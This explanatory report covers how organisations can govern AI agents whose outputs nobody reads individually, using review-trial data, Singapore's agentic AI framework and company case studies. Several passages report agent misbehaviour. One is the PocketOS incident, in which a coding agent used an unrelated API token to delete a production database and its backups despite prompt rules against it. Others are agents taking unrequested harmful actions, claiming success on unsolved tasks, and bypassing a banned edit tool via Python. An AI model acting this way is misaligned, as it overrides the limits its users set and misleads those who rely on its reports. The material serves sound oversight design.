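# Trusting the output of AI agents without human review of every item: what organisational governance can establish

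## What organisations need to know about outputs nobody has read

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan and take several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, files or payment systems. Companies, universities and public agencies use agents to write software, draft reports, answer enquiries and settle routine cases, and many now get more of this work than their staff have time to read. They still have to decide whether to rely on it, and a customer, an auditor or a court may later ask them to justify that decision.

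### Agents, outputs and review

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but most resemble the description in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A language model is given instructions and a goal, and works through a series of steps. It calls a tool, for instance to search a database or write to a file, reads the result, and moves to the next step until it has something to deliver. What an agent can do depends mainly on its tools and their permissions. For example, an agent with read-only access to a customer database may misreport its contents, and one with write access may also corrupt them.

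An *output* is one finished item an agent delivers, such as a code change, a report or a decision letter. *Per-item review* means a person examines every output before anyone uses it. *Organisation-level governance* means the rules, roles, permissions, checks and audits that apply to all of an organisation's agents rather than to a single output.

In software, the typical output is a pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues can examine before someone merges it. Under per-item review, a programmer reads every pull request. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests on public GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of the 268 merged ones it sampled in July and August 2026. The sample was small, and the count misses any colleague who read a change without recording it on GitHub. A team that merges changes without reading each one relies instead on organisation-level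 rules, for example that every change must pass the automated tests and that no agent may touch the billing code.

A well-described case involving documents comes from Purdue University. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercially available agents a field of research and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments, 1,699 pages in all. At three working days per item, a researcher would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too low. Their organisation-level rule was that a fresh agent, with no memory of the work, had to review every result.

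The outputs of an AI system can include official decisions. The Kansas Department of Labor has a new AI-enabled platform that adjudicates some matters automatically and leaves staff the cases that call for human judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Per-item review would require an official to review every ruling before it took effect. The division of cases between the platform and staff is a form of organisation-level governance because it applies to every incoming case, including any that no official opens.

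Some officials now argue against per-item review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff. Rojas wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool is still responsible for the consequences. IMDA also wants people to stay accountable, but accepts that continuous oversight of all agents' work is impractical at scale.

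### How much there is to read

Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same months. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and they don't measure quality. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

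A single agency can also reach large volumes. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security, uses an AI agent to respond to 100,000 conversations with travellers a month, according to Robles (2026), *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*.

An invented example shows how many staff it would take to review such a volume. An organisation's agents issue 100,000 short reports a month, of which 2%, or 2,000, are wrong. If a person needs ten minutes to read and judge one report, reading them all takes a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. A full-time employee works perhaps 150 hours a month, so the job needs about 111 people who do nothing else. A team of five could read 4,500 reports and would leave 95,500 unread.

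Reviewers would also find few errors. If one report in fifty were wrong, even a reader who caught every error would find one, on average, only every eight hours and twenty minutes of reading.

### Three different claims

An organisation that has read a small part of its output may still want to tell others something about all of it. It might want to say any of the following:

- "We followed our procedure."
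- "Fewer than 3% of our reports are wrong."
- "This report is right."

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Records of who or what did each step can support the claim about procedure. Somebody has to count the wrong reports, or estimate the number from a sample, to support the claim about the error rate. Somebody or something has to check an individual report to establish that it is right.

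Suppose an organisation requires a second agent to look over each report before release and record a pass or a fail. At the end of the month, the log has a complete entry for each of 100,000 reports, so the organisation has followed its procedure. But if the second agent passes everything it receives, the 2,000 wrong reports have been released with the rest. The error rate is 2%, so a promise that fewer than 1% of reports are wrong would be false. A promise of fewer than 3% would be true, but the claim "this report is right" would still be false for each person who received one of the 2,000.

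An average error rate of 2% means that a report drawn at random has a 98% chance of being right, if nothing else is known about it. Knowing more about the report can change those odds a great deal. If 5,000 of 100,000 reports concern unusually tangled files and 1,000 of those are wrong, the error rate is 20% for the tangled files and about 1% for the other 95,000. The overall rate is still 2%, but it would badly mislead anyone relying on a report about a tangled file.

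A faulty check also doesn't prove that the output is wrong. In the Purdue runs, agents built a program that computes bounds for optimisation problems (figures that the best possible solution cannot beat). Each bound comes with a certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the agents repaired the checker, only 188 of the old bounds passed, leaving 81 unsupported. Yet Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no bound among those 81 that is false. The agents had followed the procedure throughout, but the procedure was flawed, and nobody could have learned that from a log showing that every certificate had passed.

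Even when an organisation makes claims only about its procedure, it needs to distinguish approving a report from reading it, because a signature is evidence only of approval. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that once agents produce research, people can sign off on far more than they have read without outsiders being able to tell. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar problem with code. An agent finishes a change, the tests pass, and a reviewer looks over a compact summary of the edited lines. The record of these steps may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

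### What counts as wrong

The figure of 2,000 wrong reports depends on the standard used to judge them. Suppose each report summarises a customer's file and recommends what to do next. It can go wrong in at least four ways, some much harder to check than others.

A *factual error* is the simplest kind. For example, the report dates a payment 3 May, but the date in the file is 3 June. Anyone with the file can check the date in seconds, and often a program can too.

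With an *omission*, every sentence in the report is true, but the report leaves out a letter that changes the case. A reader can discover this only by going through the file, and ten minutes may not be enough for that.

*Poor judgement* is even harder to count. Suppose the report recommends refusing a refund that one experienced clerk would have paid but another might have refused. Before counting these errors, the organisation has to decide whose judgement to use as the standard, or what range of answers it will accept.

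A *harmful action* may leave no trace in the agent's report. For example, an agent might email a customer's file to a stranger while gathering material, then write a flawless report. The record of the agent's actions would show the email, but finding it afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

An organisation that counts only factual errors will therefore find a lower error rate in the same reports than one that counts all four. In the survey Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The other organisations may well review such code, but two of their reviewers could disagree about a change simply because they apply different requirements.

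Mechanical checks need a standard just as much, because a machine can only test an output against requirements that someone has written down. Some of the Purdue results come with proofs that a computer has verified step by step. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet confirmed that the formal statements in those proofs match the claims in the drafts. Until they do, the proofs establish only the formal statements, which may differ from what the drafts claim.

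### Measuring a check

Once there is a standard, an organisation can measure its output and its checks. The invented organisation, for example, has a check that flags some reports and lets the rest go out. It flags 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong reports and 4,900 of the 98,000 correct ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of a defined body of outputs that is wrong by a stated standard | 2,000 of 100,000 before the check: 2% |
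| Catch rate | The share of wrong outputs that a check stops | 1,500 of 2,000: 75% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of correct outputs that a check wrongly flags | 4,900 of 98,000: 5% |
| Escaped error | A wrong output that passes every check and goes out | Each of the remaining 500 |

The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that flags every report catches every error but saves no reading. Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most flagged reports can be correct. Here the check flags 6,400 reports, and 4,900 of them, more than three quarters, are correct. Correct reports outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the correct ones is still a large number.

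The words "a defined body" in the first row also matter, because the error rate depends on which reports are counted. If the organisation holds back everything the check flags, 93,600 reports go out and 500 of them are wrong, an error rate of about 0.5%. The 2% figure for the same month is also correct, but it covers everything the agents wrote rather than only what customers received. An organisation that quotes either figure has to say which reports it covers.

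An organisation can't calculate any of these figures until it knows which reports are wrong. In the example that number is given, but a real organisation needs *reference labels*, which are judgements of whether individual outputs are right or wrong that it trusts enough to measure other checks against. For the reports in the example, a label might come from two experienced clerks who each read the report and the whole file, with a third to settle disagreements. That takes far longer than ten minutes, so an organisation will have labels for only a small part of its output.

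Several measures that are easier to collect than a check of the output do not show whether it is correct. One is the agent's own signal that it has finished. Jarmak cites a set of 1,750 runs, covering 50 tasks and four models, in which one model submitted work in all its trials, but an independent check found the task solved in 44% of them. Another such measure is the absence of a complaint or a handover. According to Salesforce figures reported by Robles, the airport agent resolved 96% of enquiries without passing them to a person, but a traveller who gets a confident wrong answer may have no reason to ask for a person.

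Agreement between two checkers does not show that they catch errors, though it can look like confirmation. Two checkers that pass every output will agree 100% of the time and catch no errors. Jarmak therefore advises teams to build the reference labels before the automated grader.

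## How well people catch errors when they approve every item

Per-item review looks like the safest choice for an organisation with the resources to do it, so it is the natural baseline for judging arrangements with less review. Its safety depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers stop. In several such trials, reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors.

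### One dangerous command in a coding session

A large trial published in 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to stop by default and ask its user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company switched most individual and team subscribers in August 2026 to auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI check) decides whether an action may go ahead.

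To compare the two, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the company changed one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. So 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 by neither. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, 0.6 percentage points above the classifier alone.

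Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

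The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for human review in general. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that contains the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less reason to read a command closely than a developer whose own database it might delete. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier.

The company's analysis of real sessions partly addresses the second problem. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode.

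An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports weaker results for the classifier. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. For someone who carefully checks every action, the post calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression". The 1,053-tester study shows that the classifier does better than people clicking through prompts, which is a much easier standard to meet than careful review.

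### What makes review attentive

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic. These figures don't measure how well users catch errors, because nobody knows how many of the plans or actions deserved rejection. A user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one, and most single actions are probably harmless.

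Still, the gap is large, and differences between the two requests could explain it. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it describes the work as a whole. They know what they want and can change the result by objecting. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way to ask about a technical detail, perhaps after dozens of earlier prompts. Anthropic didn't test these differences separately, so it's unclear which matters most.

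Many people stop approving each action when they can. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. In interviews summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that looked more closely at what attentive reviewers do. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. In two others the checks failed visibly, and in the other two the code was correct. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

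The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed little. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, as one would expect if they were reading or thinking.

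A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Programming skill also mattered. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

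### Experts and longer reviews

Specialists can miss most major errors even when they have much longer than the seconds it takes to approve a command. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, and gave the reports to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Their later analysis of the same experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), covers 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

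Training helped reviewers a little. Two to three months after a one-day workshop or a self-study course, trained reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit.

These reviewers knew they were in a study, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. In the untrained group, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, even though they had found only about a quarter of its major errors. A reviewer can reject a paper with nine serious flaws after noticing two of them, but if an agent's report contains a single wrong figure, the reader has to catch that figure.

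The catch rate was somewhat higher in a trial with AI output. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had shifted some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. They told the participants to verify the scores and not copy them. The participants disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. Their catch rate rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four.

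The kind of error can matter even more than its size. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

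| Trial | Reviewers | Planted errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers | Nine major errors per paper | 29–33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 wrong AI scores | 44% |
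| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Wrong figures from company tables | 31–82%, by type of error |

The tasks are too different for a ranking, but the results suggest what reading everything might achieve. Suppose the invented organisation hired the 111 people it needed to read all 100,000 reports, and they performed like the experts who checked the video scores. They would stop 880 of the 2,000 wrong reports and release the other 1,120. They would also hold up 9,800 correct ones. The error rate among released reports would fall from 2% to about 1.3%. The real rate could be higher or lower, and the organisation could find out only by planting errors in its own reports.

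### Why people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment with company tables as evidence. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, and those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through.

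The first of those results is less alarming because people who had to supply a correction also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that their overall accuracy was therefore 68%, against 66% for the others. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the task was hard.

Automation bias may also be weaker among people who know the work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks that fitted their field, while most of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is another reason for caution about the result from the 1,053 testers. But the journal reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors while judging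 papers in a familiar format with no AI involved, so some of what looks like deference to a machine is ordinary difficulty in finding mistakes.

Fatigue is the simplest explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% in the coding sessions. Developers use the term *approval fatigue* when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

The problem is worse when errors are rare. If one report in fifty is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time and may never learn of the other 2%. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked an AI system at first but became "mindless" once it seemed reliable. Most trials can't measure this effect well because they plant errors far more often than errors normally occur, and reviewers who expect frequent errors probably read more carefully than those who rarely see one. In the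 experiment with company tables, for example, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

Reviewers can also lose skill, but too slowly for an experiment lasting an afternoon to detect. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the occasions when it fails. A clerk who has spent two years only approving an agent's refund decisions may no longer be able to decide a difficult refund alone.

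### The case against relying on overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents, arguing that current agents need careful oversight but weaken the abilities it requires. A user has to pursue their own goal, follow a long record of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is right because it passed the tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they become worse at noticing when these shortcuts fail.

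Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. There is much stronger evidence that overseers miss errors than that their approvals are already making agents harder to oversee.

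Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight and improve it. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and monitor whether reviewers override the agent less often as they tire.

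Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, earlier reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and argued that they had two flaws. First, the evidence suggested people couldn't do what the policies expected of them. Second, by promising a human safeguard, the policies made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

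Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement of this kind. It covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, education and decisions about public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

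This falls well short of per-item review. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether overseers can realistically do these things at each decision.

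The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether Article 14 already applies to a system depends on the system's category and the proposal's outcome.

### What a human reviewer can add

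People may have information that an automated check lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the change's history, and the user is best placed to judge that. The 1,053 testers could hardly show this advantage because the project wasn't theirs, so the six commands that only they blocked may understate how much a project's real owner would add.

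Independence from the model also helps only if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to catch the error. In one of the videos, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 reviewers recruited by Dong and colleagues accepted the explanation at first, but the AI system flagged it.

Another argument for human approval is that a person can answer for a decision. An official can explain a refusal to the applicant and face discipline for a careless one, whereas a classifier can't. This is a reason to keep a named person responsible even where that person catches few errors. Accountability may also make reviewers more attentive, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that affect automation bias. But a reviewer who has to approve 4,000 reports without time to read them may just take the blame for errors they had no realistic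 chance of finding.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether better interfaces help people catch more errors. Each study had 12 participants and used an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants saw the usual long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

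The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the most errors with the one that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

The researchers then built a new interface that spelled out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. For now it supports only the claim that the interface helps people find errors faster, which is still useful to an organisation short of reviewers.

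Feedback may help more. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of that rise, since the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. An employer could try something similar by planting known errors in agents' work and showing reviewers which ones they missed. It would probably have to keep doing this, since the journal reviewers' gains from training were short-lived.

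## Limits on what agents may do and who is responsible for them

Before an agent starts work, an organisation can restrict what it may do, to reduce the harm from errors reviewers miss, and decide who will answer for the results. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers both. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched it in January 2026, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

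MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a framework that guides organisations deploying agents. It covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reports that the government considers its existing guidelines and regulations to apply to agents but is reviewing how to strengthen them.

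### Deciding what an agent may do

The first area starts from two properties of an agent. Its *action-space* is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its *autonomy* is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

An organisation can decide which actions an agent is able to take separately from whether it needs approval to take them. For example, one coding agent might read any file without asking but be unable to change anything, while another might edit files and browse the web but need a person's approval at each step.

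IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the actions later |

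Only the first level resembles per-item review, and even there the person approves actions, which is different from checking a finished report.

The right level depends on how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, now go to an agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

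Dayos treats everything in the automatic group as reversible. That is easier to accept for password resets than for system access requests, which are in the same group. An administrator can withdraw access granted by mistake, but can't undo what the person read in the meantime.

Within the chosen level, IMDA recommends *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. An agent that summarises customer files needs to read those files but doesn't need to send email. Permissions should expire with the task or session, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

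Each agent also needs an entry in a central register and its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Otherwise a record may show that a program deleted a file but not which agent did it or for whom. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is building such a register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). However, many login systems are still built for one person per account and work poorly for an agent that acts for several people or starts other agents.

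### Who answers and who approves

In the second area, IMDA asks organisations to divide responsibility before they deploy an agent. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults.

PwC Singapore divided responsibility in a similar way for agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of each use is accountable for it, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the system. Anyone who uses a draft has to check that it is accurate and complete.

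Responsibility is harder to divide when one agent does several departments' work. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, discusses this problem in Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. An employee might ask an agent to explain the parental leave policy, calculate their entitlement and submit the request. If the entitlement is wrong, the fault could lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the leave process, so the company has to decide beforehand who is responsible.

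IMDA also recommends *checkpoints*, where an agent must stop until a person approves the next step, for high-stakes decisions and for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

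Approvers tire and stop reading, so IMDA recommends auditing them as well. One measure is the *override rate*, the share of an agent's actions that a person rejects or changes. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean the agent rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 actions and reject 20, all of them wrong. The first reviewer's agent made 20 mistakes, so the reviewer caught every one. The second reviewer's agent made 100, so 80 got through. Both have an override rate of 2%, but one has a catch rate of 100% and the other 20%. If reviewers also reject some correct actions, the figure is harder still to interpret:

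override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct actions × false-alarm rate)

To separate these quantities, the organisation can plant known errors or have experienced staff re-examine some of the approvals.

The other measure is response time. Someone who approves a long database command in two seconds has probably not read it. A slow response is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because they may have been answering email.

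### Rules in software and rules in a prompt

The third area covers technical controls. IMDA prefers rules that the surrounding software enforces, especially for risky actions, over rules written in the agent's *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do. Writing a rule in the prompt is the easiest way to forbid something, but the model can misinterpret the rule or lose track of it, and hostile text on a web page can lead the model to do something else. If the software gives the agent no way to call a tool, the agent can't call it even when the prompt fails. Software rules also apply to every user, while prompts tend to vary from user to user.

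Fixed rules don't suit every risk. Harmful content, for instance, takes too many forms for a list of banned words to catch, so IMDA accepts that a model may be better at detecting it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

Organisations should then test whether the limits hold. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit that IMDA released in October. The kit's tests check whether an agent reached the right outcome and whether it stayed within its permissions along the way.

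Even a well-tested agent may behave unexpectedly in real use, so IMDA recommends a staged rollout. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, GovTech gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tools. During this phase, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools. The second phase extends the agents to developers in other public agencies, and later to outside contractors.

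*Change control* addresses the risk that an agent will behave differently after an update even if its permissions stay the same. IMDA suggests a light review for small prompt edits and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for a new risk assessment.

The fourth area concerns users. People who deal with an organisation's agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how the agents commonly fail, and enough practice to do the core tasks without them.

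### Tencent's tiered approvals

The framework includes case studies from companies, which describe their controls but mostly don't measure how well those controls work. One covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use. By default, it can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can last permanently for a project or command. Users can relax these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to sensitive data.

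Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a command will copy a database without changing it. It can also ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. Claude Code has the same approval periods as CodeBuddy for edits and shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The protection that permission rules give depends on how users write them. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, a rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it. But a user can allow every command that begins with "git", a common tool for managing code, which permits both a harmless status check and a command that sends changes to a shared repository. Allow rules from a trusted source can also skip the safety check on commands, and users can switch to a mode that skips most approvals unless someone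 has disabled that mode.

Banning one tool may also leave an agent with another way to do the same thing. If a rule forbids CodeBuddy's editing tool from changing a file, the agent may still be able to do so by running a short Python program. Preventing this requires a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system blocks access to files and networks outside a permitted list.

### Terminal 3's payroll limits

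Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. The agent works out salaries and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims and prepares one combined bank transfer. IMDA describes how the company restricts it:

1. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that is valid only for that month. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the rules for expenses and the maximum size of the transfer.
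2. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of computer hardware. The agent receives only reference codes and reasons for any flagged items, so it has no bank details to leak.
3. The hardware compares every action with the credential and blocks anything outside it.
4. The system records each step, including blocked ones, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

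The maximum transfer is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Suppose salaries come to $500,000 and the director sets the limit at $520,000. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay $5 million, the hardware blocks the transfer. But if the agent accepts a false $300 taxi claim that fits the expense rules, the payment goes through because it breaks no limit.

The limits also depend on the figures in the credential being correct. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it for everyone.

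### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the *staging* environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, it encountered mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the deletion of production data. The agent deleted the volume with a single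 command in nine seconds, which also deleted the backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

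The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". IMDA gives the same reason for putting limits in software.

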